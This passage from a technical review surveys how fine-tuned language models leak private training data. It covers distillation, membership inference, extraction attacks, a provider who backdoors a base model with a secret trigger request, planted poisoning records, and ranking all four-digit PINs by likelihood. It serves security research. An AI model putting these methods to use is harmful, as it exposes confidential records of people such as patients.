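The arbitrary mapping is better evidence about private skills than GSM8K, which anyone can download. It shows that a student can learn part of a skill from unrelated text even when the skill exists only in private fine-tuning data. But the experimenters tested the student on the task they had taught the teacher, which began with the instruction "Apply the secret learned neural mapping." An outsider who didn't know the task existed might train the same student and never discover that it had learned any of the mapping.

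The experiment also didn't recover any training examples. The 3,000 test inputs were new, so the scores measure how well the student learned the rule, not whether it could recall any of the 50,000 examples. It learned the rule only roughly, with an average error of 3.7 per number, compared with 5.5 for always giving the average answer. A student this inaccurate would seldom get all four numbers right, and it has no way to list the inputs that the teacher trained on.

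All 50,000 examples follow the same rule, so they all push the teacher's weights towards it. At the clinic, the habit of explaining low iron in a certain way might come from hundreds of letters. A student could pick up some of that habit from unrelated text, and even a rough version would be useful. Mrs Adeyemi's PIN appears in only one letter, follows from no rule, and is useful only if recovered exactly. Its effect on the weights may be mixed up with the effects of thousands of other details, just as the attacker in the three-weight model could see only the sum of the first two weights.

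Unrelated outputs can reveal a secret even when no student is trained on them. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) describes an attack on a model explicitly instructed to conceal a secret. The attack scores the model's outputs under the model itself and uses the token likelihoods to identify the secret.

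## Do a teacher's probabilities pass on facts it memorised?

Mrs Adeyemi's PIN follows no rule, so a student trained only on the teacher's outputs about other patients shouldn't learn it unless those outputs contain traces of it.

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested whether a teacher's probabilities pass on isolated facts it has memorised. They trained a teacher on random inputs with random labels until it had memorised the pairs. They then trained a student on the teacher's soft labels for some of the inputs and tested it on the rest. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so a student that beats chance on the held-out pairs must have got the information from the teacher's memory of them.

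In a small demonstration, each input was a point on a plane with one of 20 possible labels, and the student saw 60% of the points. A student trained on the labels alone got about 6% of the held-out points right, close to the 5% expected from guessing. A student trained on soft labels, which are the teacher's probabilities for each label, got about 66% right.

### Solving for the teacher's weights

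The effect is easiest to follow when the teacher is a logistic regression, a model with one weight for each number in the input. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results to get a logit z, and outputs "yes" if z is positive. The probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so anyone who sees the exact probability can calculate z.

Suppose the teacher has two weights, 3 and −1, and has memorised three pairs:

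| Input | Teacher's logit | Label | Does the student see the logit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3 × 1 − 2 = 1 | yes | Yes |
| (2, 1) | 3 × 2 − 1 = 5 | yes | Yes |
| (−1, 1) | 3 × (−1) − 1 = −4 | no | No |

The student's two equations, w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 and 2w₁ + w₂ = 5, have only one solution, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1. These weights give the third input a logit of −4 and the label "no". From the two "yes" labels alone, the student could infer only that both sums were positive. The weights w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2 and the weights w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1 both fit those labels, but the first pair gives the third input the label "yes" and the second gives it "no".

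Behrens and Zdeborová's version had 1,600 weights. If the teacher memorises 2,000 pairs and the student sees the logits for 80% of them, the student has 1,600 equations for the teacher's 1,600 unknown weights. It can solve for them and then work out the other 400 labels. In the experiment, held-out accuracy passed 99% at almost exactly this point. With somewhat fewer pairs, the student couldn't determine every weight, but it could still do better than chance.

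The teacher also has a limit. By a theorem of Thomas Cover's from 1965, a model of this kind can memorise at most about two random labels per weight, or 3,200 here, and the measured limit was about 3,140. Let n be the number of pairs, d the number of weights and ρ the share of pairs that the student sees. The student can recover everything the teacher memorised if

d/ρ ≤ n ≤ 2d

Below this range, the student has too few equations. Above it, the student can still copy the teacher, but the teacher has not memorised all the labels. The range is empty if ρ is less than one half, so to fully recover a two-label teacher, the student needs the teacher's logits for at least half of the facts the teacher memorised.

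The student needs a smaller share when there are more possible labels. A teacher with c labels has c weights for each input number, but each query also returns c scores, so about d queries are still enough. The teacher's capacity, however, grows roughly in proportion to c/log c. Behrens and Zdeborová found both patterns when they varied c from 2 to 50.

They also tried networks with a hidden layer, where solving a set of linear equations no longer works and the student has to find the teacher's function by training. In one run, the teacher had memorised 100,000 pairs with 100 labels, and the student saw 65% of them. The student's accuracy on the held-out pairs was moderate at first, then jumped to 100% partway through training. Before the jump, it did about as well as a control student whose soft labels came from other inputs with the same label, so it was apparently learning the labels it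 was shown before it found the teacher's function.

Leakage can occur with real data too. One test on modular addition (clock arithmetic) used a teacher whose training stopped after it had memorised its examples but before it had learned the general rule. Some students did better on sums that the teacher had memorised but that were held out from their own training than on sums that neither model had seen. Behrens (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation for Random Data*, also found leakage after randomising real-world data.

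### Temperature and the smallest probabilities

Temperature matters because it affects how clearly the probabilities given to the student distinguish different logits, such as 1 and 5. At temperature 1, these logits correspond to probabilities of 73.1% and 99.3%. At temperature 0.1, both probabilities are above 99.99%, so the soft label is practically a "yes". At temperature 10, they are 52.5% and 62.2%, which are easy to tell apart. At extremely high temperatures, every probability approaches 50% and the difference disappears again. Most of the neural-network experiments used a temperature of 20.

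A company can't rely on a low temperature to hide the soft labels if it returns precise log-probabilities for every token. An attacker can use them to calculate all the differences between logits, then recalculate the soft labels at any temperature. Rounding the log-probabilities, or returning only text, would remove some of that information.

The small probabilities also mattered. In a network with 100 labels, Behrens and Zdeborová replaced the smallest entries of each soft label with zeros. Zeroing just one of the 100 entries made the student much worse than the teacher in a setting where the two would otherwise have matched.

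In another test, they removed every training input with a particular label but left that label's entries in the other inputs' soft labels. The student still did well on held-out inputs with the missing label. When they instead kept those inputs and set the label's entries to zero in all the others, accuracy on that label collapsed. Much of the information about one memorised fact was therefore in the low probabilities the teacher gave on questions about other facts.

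They suggest that an attacker who sees only the top K scores may be unable to recover held-out facts. The test doesn't quite show this, though it is plausible. Setting a missing score to zero wrongly marks that label as impossible, as in the sparse top-K method, but an attacker can leave missing scores out of the calculation instead. For a linear teacher with 100 labels, an attacker who sees 20 scores per query instead of 100 should in principle need only about five times as many queries, but nobody has tested this on a language model.

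### Six thousand random facts in GPT-2

The closest test to a real language model used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each of 6,000 inputs was a sequence of three random numbers between 1 and 1,000, paired with one of 1,000 labels at random. Behrens and Zdeborová added a layer to GPT-2 to score the labels and trained this teacher to memorise the pairs. They then trained students, which started from the same pretrained model, on the teacher's soft labels at a temperature of 20.

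| Sequences the student saw | Held-out sequences | Held-out accuracy | Correct held-out labels | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 (20%) | 4,800 | 21.3% | about 1,020 | 5 |
| 3,000 (50%) | 3,000 | 52.4% | about 1,570 | 3 |
| 4,800 (80%) | 1,200 | 65.2% | about 780 | 1 |

Even the student that saw a fifth of the sequences was over 200 times more accurate than guessing. None of the students recovered everything, though some of the simpler networks had. The sequences were partly related, because each number appears in about 18 of them. What the teacher memorised about one sequence may therefore affect its answers to others that share a number, which would help the student. A patient's PIN might have no such links to other letters.

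The attacker in this experiment also has a lot of information and access. Suppose the clinic's model had memorised a three-digit code for each of 6,000 patients. To repeat the best result, an attacker would need the details of 4,800 patients exactly as they appear in the training data, and the server would have to return the probabilities of all 1,000 codes for each patient. The attacker would also need the clinic's base model. They would need the details of the other 1,200 patients too, because the student can answer questions about those patients but can't list them.

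Someone with all of this could ask the teacher about the 1,200 patients directly. The student would help them only if the clinic blocked those questions. The student is more of a danger when it is given to others. If the clinic distilled its model into a smaller one and published the smaller model, believing that only the teacher had been trained on the confidential letters, the published model might still contain some of the codes.

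An attacker doesn't need the training inputs for a linear teacher, because the answers to any 1,600 independent queries determine its weights. Whether an attacker needs them for GPT-2 is an open question, because every query in the experiment was a sequence the teacher had memorised.

### Memorised exam answers

Research on cheating in AI tests comes closer to an answer, because the student trains on different questions from the ones the teacher memorised. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, trained teachers on the answers to GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions. They distilled these teachers into students using medical exam questions, then tested the students on GPQA.

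A very small student, a two-layer version of BERT, scored 74%. A similar model trained on the medical questions without the cheating teacher scored 26%, about the same as guessing. Students from the Llama family, which are much more like the models companies fine-tune today, scored only 30% to 39%. Ordinary medical knowledge may explain part of those scores, because there was no Llama student with an honest teacher for comparison.

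A leak as large as BERT's seems to be unusual. Luo, Vázquez and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*, tested the same idea on eight classification benchmarks and found statistically significant gains on only two. When they made the training and test questions less alike on two benchmarks that had shown little effect, the gains grew.

The newest test, *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026), used current language models and even less relevant training text. The teachers had trained on GPQA questions and answers, and the students learned from the teachers' responses to Dolly, a public set of general instructions. Four students from the Qwen and Gemma families gained an average of 4.8 percentage points on GPQA, whether they trained on the teachers' text or their logits. With number sequences instead of Dolly,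 the average gain was 3.2 points from text and 1.9 from logits.

These numbers are small for a test of 198 questions. For the smallest Qwen student, the experimenters also distilled from a teacher that had not trained on GPQA. The student of the GPQA-trained teacher answered 10 more questions correctly with Dolly text and 8 more with Dolly logits, but only 3 more with number-sequence text and 2 more with number-sequence logits, differences that could easily be noise. The Qwen teacher had gained 32 points from its training, so its students picked up only a fraction of the improvement. Because GPQA questions have real answers, unlike random labels, some of what the students picked up may be scientific knowledge rather than memory of particular answers.

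### Can a student reveal who was in the training data?

Some researchers have hoped that distilling a model would protect its original training data. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, found that distillation alone gives limited protection. Their membership inference attacks could succeed even when nobody had queried the teacher on any of its private training examples.

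Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) studied this in language models in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*. They split 11,000 of the Dolly examples into a private half for the teacher and a public half for the student, so anything the student revealed about the private half must have come through the teacher. They used six distillation methods and three families of models, then ran seven membership inference attacks on the resulting models.

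The main measure was AUC, the probability that an attack gives a higher score to a random training example than to a random text from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The best attacks on the teachers had AUCs between 0.93 and 0.98. One of the stronger attacks on the students had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.83, depending on the distillation method. Smaller students leaked less but were worse at their tasks.

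An attacker usually wants to be confident about particular people, and an AUC of 0.83 doesn't show whether that is possible. So Zhang and colleagues also measured what share of the training examples each attack identified when it wrongly flagged only 1% of the outside texts. The average over the seven attacks was 18% for the GPT-2 teacher and 37% for the teacher from Meta's OPT family. For their students, it was about 1.6% and 1.8%, compared with 1% for guessing. Out of 1,000 private examples and 1,000 outside ones, a typical attack on a student would correctly identify 16 to 18 and wrongly flag 10.

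Students trained only on the teacher's text were the most exposed under this stricter measure. In the OPT family, attacks on these students found 67% more private examples than attacks on other students. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the teacher sometimes writing out private sentences it has memorised, which the student then trains on directly.

Low scores from standard attacks don't prove that a student is safe, though. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) studied a different arrangement, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies the target probabilities. The teacher has the confidential reference answer in its prompt, but the student never sees it. A simple test of the student's loss on that answer did barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.516 for one mathematics model.

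Their attack instead has the target student generate several new answers to a question, with the reference answer included in the prompt. For each token, it compares the student's log-probability with the highest log-probability from eight comparison models trained without that record. On the same mathematics model, the student exceeded all eight at only 7% of tokens, but the largest excesses came from training records about 83% of the time. Because averaging over all tokens hides this, the attack counts mainly the positive differences, which raised the average AUC over 15 students to 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best existing attack on each student.

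In the main version of the attack, Lu and colleagues assume the attacker has access to the student's token probabilities, its base model, the teacher, the training settings and similar data for training the eight comparison models. The attacker must also have the complete record, including the confidential answer.

### Does the student repeat the private text?

Zhang and colleagues also checked how many tokens of each private example a model could reproduce, up to 32. For 11.35% of the examples, the student and teacher reproduced the same number of tokens. They report this as students being able to "memorize 11.35% of the same samples that the teacher memorizes", but the matching number could be small, so the result doesn't show that an outsider could read about a ninth of the memorised records.

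Membership attacks worked well on creative writing and brainstorming but poorly on classification and on questions whose answer is in the prompt. Students reproduced these last two kinds of example better than the creative writing and brainstorming ones. This may be partly because short, predictable answers are easy to reproduce without having memorised anything.

The best evidence on exact copying comes from Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*. They fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million passages from the web and distilled that model into a 1.4-billion-parameter student. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly.

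The teacher had memorised 0.33% of the passages. An ordinary model of the student's size, fine-tuned on the same passages without a teacher, had memorised 0.17%, and the student 0.07%. The student memorised the least even though it trained on the private passages themselves, with the teacher's probabilities as targets. This gave it a big advantage over an outsider, who would not have those passages.

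Borkar and colleagues checked what the student had learned from the teacher by looking at 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised but the ordinary small model had not. The student had memorised 18 of them. Nearly everything else it memorised was easy text that the ordinary model had memorised too. When a small model can't predict a difficult passage, standard training keeps pushing it to give the exact words a high probability. Borkar and colleagues think distillation lets the student stay uncertain instead.

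Raising the distillation temperature reduced this copying further. But higher temperatures helped Behrens and Zdeborová's student models recover held-out labels, and Jagielski and colleagues found that lower temperatures made membership inference harder. The experiments measure different things, and a student may learn enough from softened probabilities to favour the right label out of 1,000 without being able to write 50 correct tokens in a row.

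Training on the teacher's text again passed on more of its memorised passages than training on its probabilities did. Borkar and colleagues gave the teacher the first 50 tokens of every private passage and trained another student on what it wrote. That student memorised about as many passages overall as the student trained on probabilities, but 50 of them were ones that only the teacher had memorised, compared with 18 for the other student.

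## Can the fine-tuning examples themselves be recovered?

The teacher may output parts of the clinic's letters, so an outsider who wants them doesn't need to train a student. In most attacks, the attacker has the teacher generate many candidate texts, then ranks them to pick out the ones that came from the training data.

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) tried to recover training examples from GPT-2. They generated 200,000 texts with each of three sampling methods, ranked each collection in six ways, and checked 100 high-ranking texts from each of the 18 combinations. They found 604 different passages that GPT-2 had memorised from the web.

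Ranking candidates by likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the whole text, worked badly. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, only 9 of the 100 texts checked under this ranking were memorised. Many of the others just repeated a phrase, which gave them a high likelihood because repetition is easy to predict. Comparing GPT-2's score with that of a smaller GPT-2 raised the number to 41. Comparing GPT-2's score instead with how far a file-compression program could shrink the text raised the number to 59. Both comparisons lower the rank of text that is easy to predict even without memorisation.

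The smaller GPT-2 was an imperfect reference because it had trained on the same web pages. An attacker who targets a fine-tuned model can often use the base model as a better reference, since it has never seen the private data.

### Why a ratio ranks better than a likelihood

Suppose the clinic's teacher writes three sentences. One mentions ferritin 9 (ferritin is a protein that stores iron) and comes from a real patient's letter. Another mentions ferritin 12, which the teacher made up, and the third is a stock phrase. Each loss below is the total over all the tokens in a sentence.

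| Sentence | Teacher's loss | Base model's loss | Likelihood ratio | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please call the clinic if you have any questions. | 4 | 7 | 20 | 0.57 |
| Your ferritin is 12, so take one tablet every day. | 9 | 20 | 60,000 | 0.45 |
| Your ferritin is 9, so take one tablet every other day. | 10 | 27 | 24 million | 0.37 |

Ranking candidate sentences by likelihood, which is equivalent to ranking them by lowest loss, can put stock phrases above real training sentences, because the specific details in those sentences are often less predictable, even for a model that has memorised them.

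The likelihood ratio divides the teacher's probability for a sentence by the base model's. Since a loss is a negative log probability, the ratio equals e^(base model's loss − teacher's loss). For the real sentence, the ratio is e¹⁷, or about 24 million, which now ranks it first.

Some attacks instead divide the teacher's loss by the base model's and look for the candidate with the lowest ratio. Both measures rank the candidates here in the same order, but they can disagree. A short phrase whose loss fell from 4 to 1 would have a loss ratio of 0.25, which would rank it above the real sentence, even though the phrase's likelihood ratio is only 20.

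Neither measure is perfect. The invented sentence also has a high likelihood ratio, because the teacher learned how the clinic writes about ferritin during fine-tuning. A fairer comparison would use a model trained on the other 7,999 letters. That model would also have learned the clinic's style, so it would differ from the teacher only in not having trained on the one missing letter. But an outsider can't train this model without access to the other letters.

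### More than half of a fine-tuning set

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Pandora's White-Box*, showed how much the base model helps. They fine-tuned six Pythia models for one pass through the training data, then tried to tell 500 training texts from 500 others. The AUC was between 0.61 and 0.78 with the teacher's loss alone, and between 0.95 and 0.99 with the loss ratio. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the outside texts, they identified 5% to 6% of the training texts with the loss alone and 93% to 97% with the loss ratio.

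That attacker already had the texts, whereas extraction means recovering them from the model. To test extraction, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 1,000 texts (about 660 pages) from the Pile, a public collection of many kinds of writing. For each of 500 samples, they gave the teacher 50 tokens, had it write 20 continuations and kept the one with the best loss ratio. They counted the attack as successful only if the next 50 tokens matched the original exactly.

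| Model | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs | 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0% | 1.6% | 53.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 1.6% | 47.2% | 87.4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.8% | 7.8% | 59.2% | 89.8% |
| Llama-7B | 0.6% | 9.8% | 60.2% | 90.2% |
| Llama-7B-chat | 0.4% | 14.4% | 62.2% | 89.2% |

After one epoch of fine-tuning, an attacker could recognise nearly every training text but extract almost none of them. After three epochs, the attacker could extract about half. Wang and colleagues say the share was more than half for every model, but it was slightly less than half for Pythia-1.4B.

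It's a strong assumption that an attacker knows 50 tokens of a confidential text, so they also considered attackers who know only the first two, four or eight. For these cases, they calculated the probability that the teacher would write the true continuation, rather than running the full attack. A continuation with a probability of 0.1 has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20 attempts.

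After three epochs, between 35% and 52% of the 50-token continuations had a probability above 0.1 given only two tokens, depending on the model. Given eight tokens, the range was 51% to 71%, about the same as with 50. After two epochs, at most 14% of the continuations passed the same threshold given two tokens.

Wang and colleagues suggest that someone who knows only patients' names could extract their records from a hospital's model. That may be true if each record starts with a name, but extraction depends on how distinctive the opening is. Texts from the Pile start in many ways, whereas thousands of the clinic's letters might start with "Dear Mrs". The probabilities of all the possible continuations of those two words add up to one, so at most nine can each have a probability above 0.1. An attacker would therefore need enough of the letter to single out the patient.

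### Recovering the other half of a pair

Li and Wang consider an attacker who knows one half of a training pair and wants the other. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on a public set of instructions and answers, then first tried simply sending it 10,000 of the instructions. None of its replies matched the training answer exactly.

The model had still learned a lot about the answers. When Li and Wang gave it the true answer up to a certain point, it predicted the next token correctly 83% of the time. But if mistakes were independent, a model with that accuracy would get a 100-token answer entirely right only about once in 130 million. An early mistake also affects the tokens after it. If the training answer starts with a line of code and the model starts with "Here's", the rest will probably be different too.

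Their attack, differentiation-based extraction, looks for tokens to which the teacher gave a fairly low probability, since the answer may have departed from the training example there. It replaces each of these tokens with the second most likely one and has the teacher generate the rest of the answer. In the clinic example, the teacher gave "iron" a probability of only 63.6%, so the attack might try "sodium" instead. The attacker also collects answers from a base model and uses them to choose two of the teacher's versions. The first is the version most like the base model's answers, in case the teacher barely learned the example, and the second is the version least like the teacher's other attempts, in case it learned the example very well.

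These criteria are nearly opposite, and the attacker can't tell which to trust. When the goal was to recover a response, the version closest to the base model's answers was the better match 54% of the time, and the outlier was better 46% of the time.

Li and Wang tested the attack on two 7-billion-parameter models, one fine-tuned on 3,000 coding examples and the other on 3,000 mathematics examples. They stopped training when the loss on held-out examples was lowest. Their main measure was BLEU, which scores the overlap of short word sequences between two texts, usually on a scale from 0 to 1.

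| What the attacker knows | What the attacker wants | Subject | BLEU, direct questions | BLEU, differentiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction | Response | Code | 0.651 | 0.676 |
| Whole instruction | Response | Mathematics | 0.390 | 0.445 |
| A quarter of the instruction's words | Response | Code | 0.569 | 0.614 |
| A quarter of the instruction's words | Response | Mathematics | 0.227 | 0.296 |
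| Whole response | Instruction | Code | 0.388 | 0.433 |
| Whole response | Instruction | Mathematics | 0.181 | 0.227 |

Instructions were harder to recover than responses because many questions have the same answer. If a response is just "42", the instruction could be almost any sum that comes to 42.

Across all settings, differentiation did about 10% better on average than direct questions. The improvement was larger with WildChat, a set of a million real conversations with ChatGPT, where BLEU rose from 0.210 to 0.313. Even at that score, the recovered text resembles the training response but is far from an exact copy.

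Pi, Luo and colleagues (2026) object in *Stealing supervised fine tuning samples* that choosing candidates by similarity in meaning can favour a good paraphrase over the memorised original. They use the base model in both steps. As the teacher generates text, their attack adds the difference between the teacher's and the base model's logits to the teacher's own, which exaggerates whatever fine-tuning changed. In the clinic's five-token model, this raises the probability of "iron" from 64% to 86%.

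Exaggerating the difference helps if the prompt already leads the teacher to reproduce one memorised clinic letter, because it then makes that letter's next word more likely. Otherwise, it makes the clinic's most common wording more likely. In that case, if the true next word were "sodium", exaggeration would lower its probability from 23% to 12%.

Pi and colleagues rank the finished candidates by the loss ratio, calculated on the missing half of the pair given the known half. This tests memorisation more directly than comparing meanings does, and they report better results than earlier methods on data from several fields. The attacker has to know one half of each pair and see both models' logits.

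### A base model that leaks on request

An attacker who influenced the training needs much less access. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies a dishonest provider who tampers with a base model before releasing it. After a company fine-tunes that model on private data, the provider can recover fine-tuning examples from its text output alone.

The attack depends on a common default in training software, which is to calculate the loss on the instructions as well as the responses. The model therefore learns to predict both, but it normally writes only responses, so customers don't see what it learned about the instructions. The provider trains the base model to answer a secret request by repeating an instruction from its training data that starts with a given word. When the company later fine-tunes the model, the model learns the company's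 instructions, and the secret request makes it repeat those instead.

Zhang and colleagues checked this explanation on instructions that start with "Please". They compared the next words the model had learned to expect in a user's instruction with the ones it wrote in reply to the secret request. The KL divergence between the two distributions was 0.61 nats without the tampering and 0.11 nats with it.

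The experiments used four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 5,000 examples from either Dolly or a financial dataset. The provider had to guess how the private instructions started. The 50 most common opening words in public datasets covered 88.5% of the Dolly instructions and 96.4% of the financial ones. After discarding words that seemed wrong, the provider collected 2,000 replies for each remaining word. In the best case, these replies contained 76.3% of the 5,000 private instructions word for word. When the provider knew all the opening words, the figure reached 94.9% for Qwen2.5-32B.

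These percentages are not directly comparable with those in *Pandora's White-Box*, where the attacker had to commit to one answer per text. Here, an instruction counts as recovered if it appears anywhere among the replies, and 50 opening words produce up to 100,000 replies, many of them wrong. Zhang and colleagues score each reply by doubling the length of the opening it shares with a real instruction and dividing by the combined length of the two texts. Even when the opening word was correct, scores averaged between 20% and 50%. The attacker still has to pick out the genuine instructions, though repetition may help because memorised instructions probably appear more often than invented ones.

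In one test on Dolly with Qwen2.5-7B, the attack recovered 39.6% of the instructions from the tampered model and still recovered 9.1%, or about 455, from the untampered one. Some of those 455 may have been short, common questions that any model could produce by chance.

The provider recovers the instructions but not the responses. At the clinic, the instructions are patients' lab results, which may be more sensitive than the letters. The provider could send the lab results back to the teacher and get new letters, but these might not match what the doctors wrote.

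### A contributor who plants questions

Furukawa and Oprea (September 2026) study a contributor who has less control than a dishonest provider. The contributor plants records that each pair a request for a question on some topic, such as matrices, with a suitable question, and hopes the model will learn to answer similar requests with other people's questions. A neighbouring practice could do this to the clinic by planting requests for an example patient with low iron, each answered with a set of lab results.

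The experimenters mixed 50, 100 or 200 planted records with 5,040 ordinary ones and fine-tuned four models for three epochs. They then asked the models for questions on about 400 topics, collecting an average of 100 replies per topic. They counted a training question as recovered if a reply matched it nearly word for word.

Planting 50 records raised the share of questions recovered from Qwen2.5-14B from 2.38% to 8.84% on one mathematics dataset, or from about 120 questions to about 450. For Llama-3.1-8B on a dataset of mathematics and code, the share rose from 1.90% to 5.85%. Planting more records didn't always increase recovery, and for some models planting barely raised it at all. With 100 planted records, recovery from Qwen2.5-7B rose only from 1.19% to 1.28% on the second dataset.

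The contributor had less success when the company collected its data from conversations with its own chatbot, where the contributor can write the requests but the chatbot writes the replies. On the mathematics dataset, recovery from Qwen2.5-14B was 3.49%, compared with 8.44% when the contributor could submit complete records.

Furukawa and Oprea also repeated the dishonest provider's attack on their own datasets. It recovered between 0.2% and 4.5% of the questions, in some cases fewer than they got from an ordinary fine-tuned model whose training hadn't been attacked. That is far below the 76.3% Zhang and colleagues reported, even though Furukawa and Oprea accepted near matches and Zhang and colleagues required exact ones. The reason isn't clear. Specialised mathematics questions may be harder to extract by prompting with their opening words than general instructions are, but Zhang and colleagues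 say their attack also worked on a mathematics dataset. The 76.3% is best treated as what a provider can achieve in favourable conditions.

Extracting more questions doesn't necessarily produce a better copy of the model. Furukawa and Oprea sent extracted questions back to a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and trained new models on its answers. On held-out questions, the base model's answers had an average BLEU of 24.0 out of 100 and the fine-tuned model's had 32.5. A copy trained on questions extracted without poisoning scored 30.3, and one trained on those extracted with poisoning scored 31.0. Poisoning had more than tripled the share of questions recovered from the fine-tuned model, from 1.84% to 6.48% in the main test, but it barely improved the copy.

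### What counts as a match

The real sentence from the clinic's letter was "Your ferritin is 9, so take one tablet every other day." Suppose an attack produces the same sentence with 12 in place of 9. Exact matching counts this as a failure. Furukawa and Oprea instead use Levenshtein similarity, which is based on the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Changing 9 to 12 takes two character edits in a sentence of 56 characters, so the similarity is 0.96, above the 0.80 threshold they used for the mathematics dataset.

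This sentence would be as useful to a competitor as the original, but someone who wanted the patient's test result would get the wrong one.

The looser measure compares meanings and ignores differences in wording or numbers. For the same attack on the poisoned Qwen2.5-14B, it raised measured recovery from 8.44% to 10.08% on the mathematics dataset and about threefold, from 2.59% to 8.08%, on the mathematics and code dataset.

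Approximate measures can also produce matches where nothing private has leaked. Li and Wang tried two older attacks that don't target a particular example, and compared 10,000 outputs from each with their whole mathematics dataset. For the better attack, 3.22% of the outputs shared at least 25 consecutive tokens with a training example. When Li and Wang read the matches, they found no real extractions. Over three quarters of the matches were lists of multiple-choice options such as "(a) 15 (b) 16 (c) 17".

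A good control is to run the same attack on the base model. Furukawa and Oprea's base models produced between 0.04% and 0.51% of the mathematics questions nearly word for word, compared with 1.84% to 2.38% after ordinary fine-tuning, so most of the fine-tuned models' matches do come from the fine-tuning data. BLEU scores are harder to interpret. Before any fine-tuning, the best reply to each request already had an average BLEU of 0.31 to 0.35 on a scale of 0 to 1. Two answers to the same mathematics problem naturally share many words, so a BLEU of 0.4 alone is poor evidence of memorisation.

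Exact matching has the opposite weakness because it misses near copies. In Li and Wang's first test, 152 of the 10,000 replies had a BLEU above 0.9, but none counted as exact. A copy of a patient's letter that differed only by a comma would still expose the patient's private information.

### How much the scores add

| Attack | What the attacker sees | What the attacker knows or controls | Epochs | Match | Result |
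|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss ratio, long opening | Text and losses | 50 tokens of the text, base model | 3 | Exact, 50 tokens | 47–62% |
| Loss ratio, long opening | Text and losses | 50 tokens of the text, base model | 4 | Exact, 50 tokens | 80–90% |
| Loss ratio, short opening | Text and losses | 2 tokens of the text, base model | 3 | Exact, 50 tokens | 35–52% likely to appear in 20 attempts |
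| Differentiation | Text and logits | All or part of one half of a pair, some base model | Lowest validation loss | Approximate | BLEU 0.676 for code, 0.445 for mathematics |
| Token modulation and loss ratio | Text and logits | One half of a pair, base model | – | Aims at exact text | Better than earlier methods |
| Dishonest provider | Text | Tampered with the base model | – | Exact instruction | Up to 76.3% |
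| Dishonest provider, ideal case | Text | Tampered with the base model, all opening words | – | Exact instruction | 94.9% |
| Poisoning contributor | Text | Subject of the data, 50 planted records | 3 | Nearly word for word | Up to 8.84% |

The number of epochs doesn't explain the differences by itself. Three epochs exposed about half of the texts in *Pandora's White-Box* but only around 2% of the questions in Furukawa and Oprea's ordinary fine-tuned models. The first attacker had 50 tokens of each text, while the second had only a topic. Other training settings matter too. Wang and colleagues used ten times the learning rate of Li and Wang, but also a different training algorithm.

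In *Pandora's White-Box*, the attacker needs the scores only to rank candidates. The fine-tuned teacher generated all the candidates, so an interface that returns log-probabilities for generated tokens is enough. The attacker can add these up to get the teacher's loss on each candidate and compute the base model's loss locally.

The loss ratio greatly improved membership inference, but it may have added much less to extraction. For Pythia-2.8B after three epochs, 64.6% of the true continuations had a probability above 0.05, and the attack recovered 59.2%. The main limit was whether the teacher would generate the true continuation at all. If that continuation has a probability of one half, it will appear about ten times in 20 attempts, and an attacker with no scores could pick the most frequent reply. The scores matter more when the true continuation appears only once or twice. All of Wang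 and colleagues' results for this attack use the loss ratio, so they don't show how well the text-only version would work.

Tests on pretraining data also suggest that ranking adds little. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* compared many ranking methods on GPT-Neo-1.3B, with 20 candidates for each of 1,000 texts. Most did no better than plain likelihood, and a few did worse. Changing how the model generated the candidates had a larger effect, raising exact recovery from 38.8% to 50.7%. The comparison didn't include the loss ratio because a pretrained model has no base model to be compared with.

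A strong membership test can even be a poor way to rank candidates. Wang and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell Pythia-1.4B's pretraining texts from other human writing. Asked to pick the true continuation from among 20 that the model had written, they succeeded only 15% and 22% of the time. Similar classifiers that had trained on the model's own writing succeeded about 90% of the time. (All four used the model's internal gradients, which a customer would not have.)

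Differentiation-based extraction does about 10% better than direct questions, a gain that comes from combining the teacher's probabilities with a base model. The choice of base model hardly mattered in a test on 100 mathematics examples. BLEU was 0.465 with the true base model and 0.463 with Gemma-7B, a different company's model, compared with 0.387 for direct questions. Pi and colleagues' attack needs logits both to generate and to rank candidates, so it can't run on text alone.

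Neither the dishonest provider nor the poisoning contributor uses the teacher's probabilities, but the contributor does use the other half of the likelihood ratio. Furukawa and Oprea measure how improbable each reply is under a small, unrelated model, and send more requests on topics that produce improbable replies. Sending more requests overall also helped. With more requests, the attack on Qwen2.5-7B recovered 19.31% of the mathematics questions nearly word for word, using only text.

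## Can an attacker identify one secret value?

A recovered letter with one wrong digit in Mrs Adeyemi's PIN would count as a near-perfect match, but the wrong PIN wouldn't open her records. An attacker who wants only the PIN has an easier method, which doesn't require the teacher to write it. There are only 10,000 four-digit PINs, so the attacker can put each one into the sentence that contains the PIN and rank the versions by the probability the teacher assigns them.

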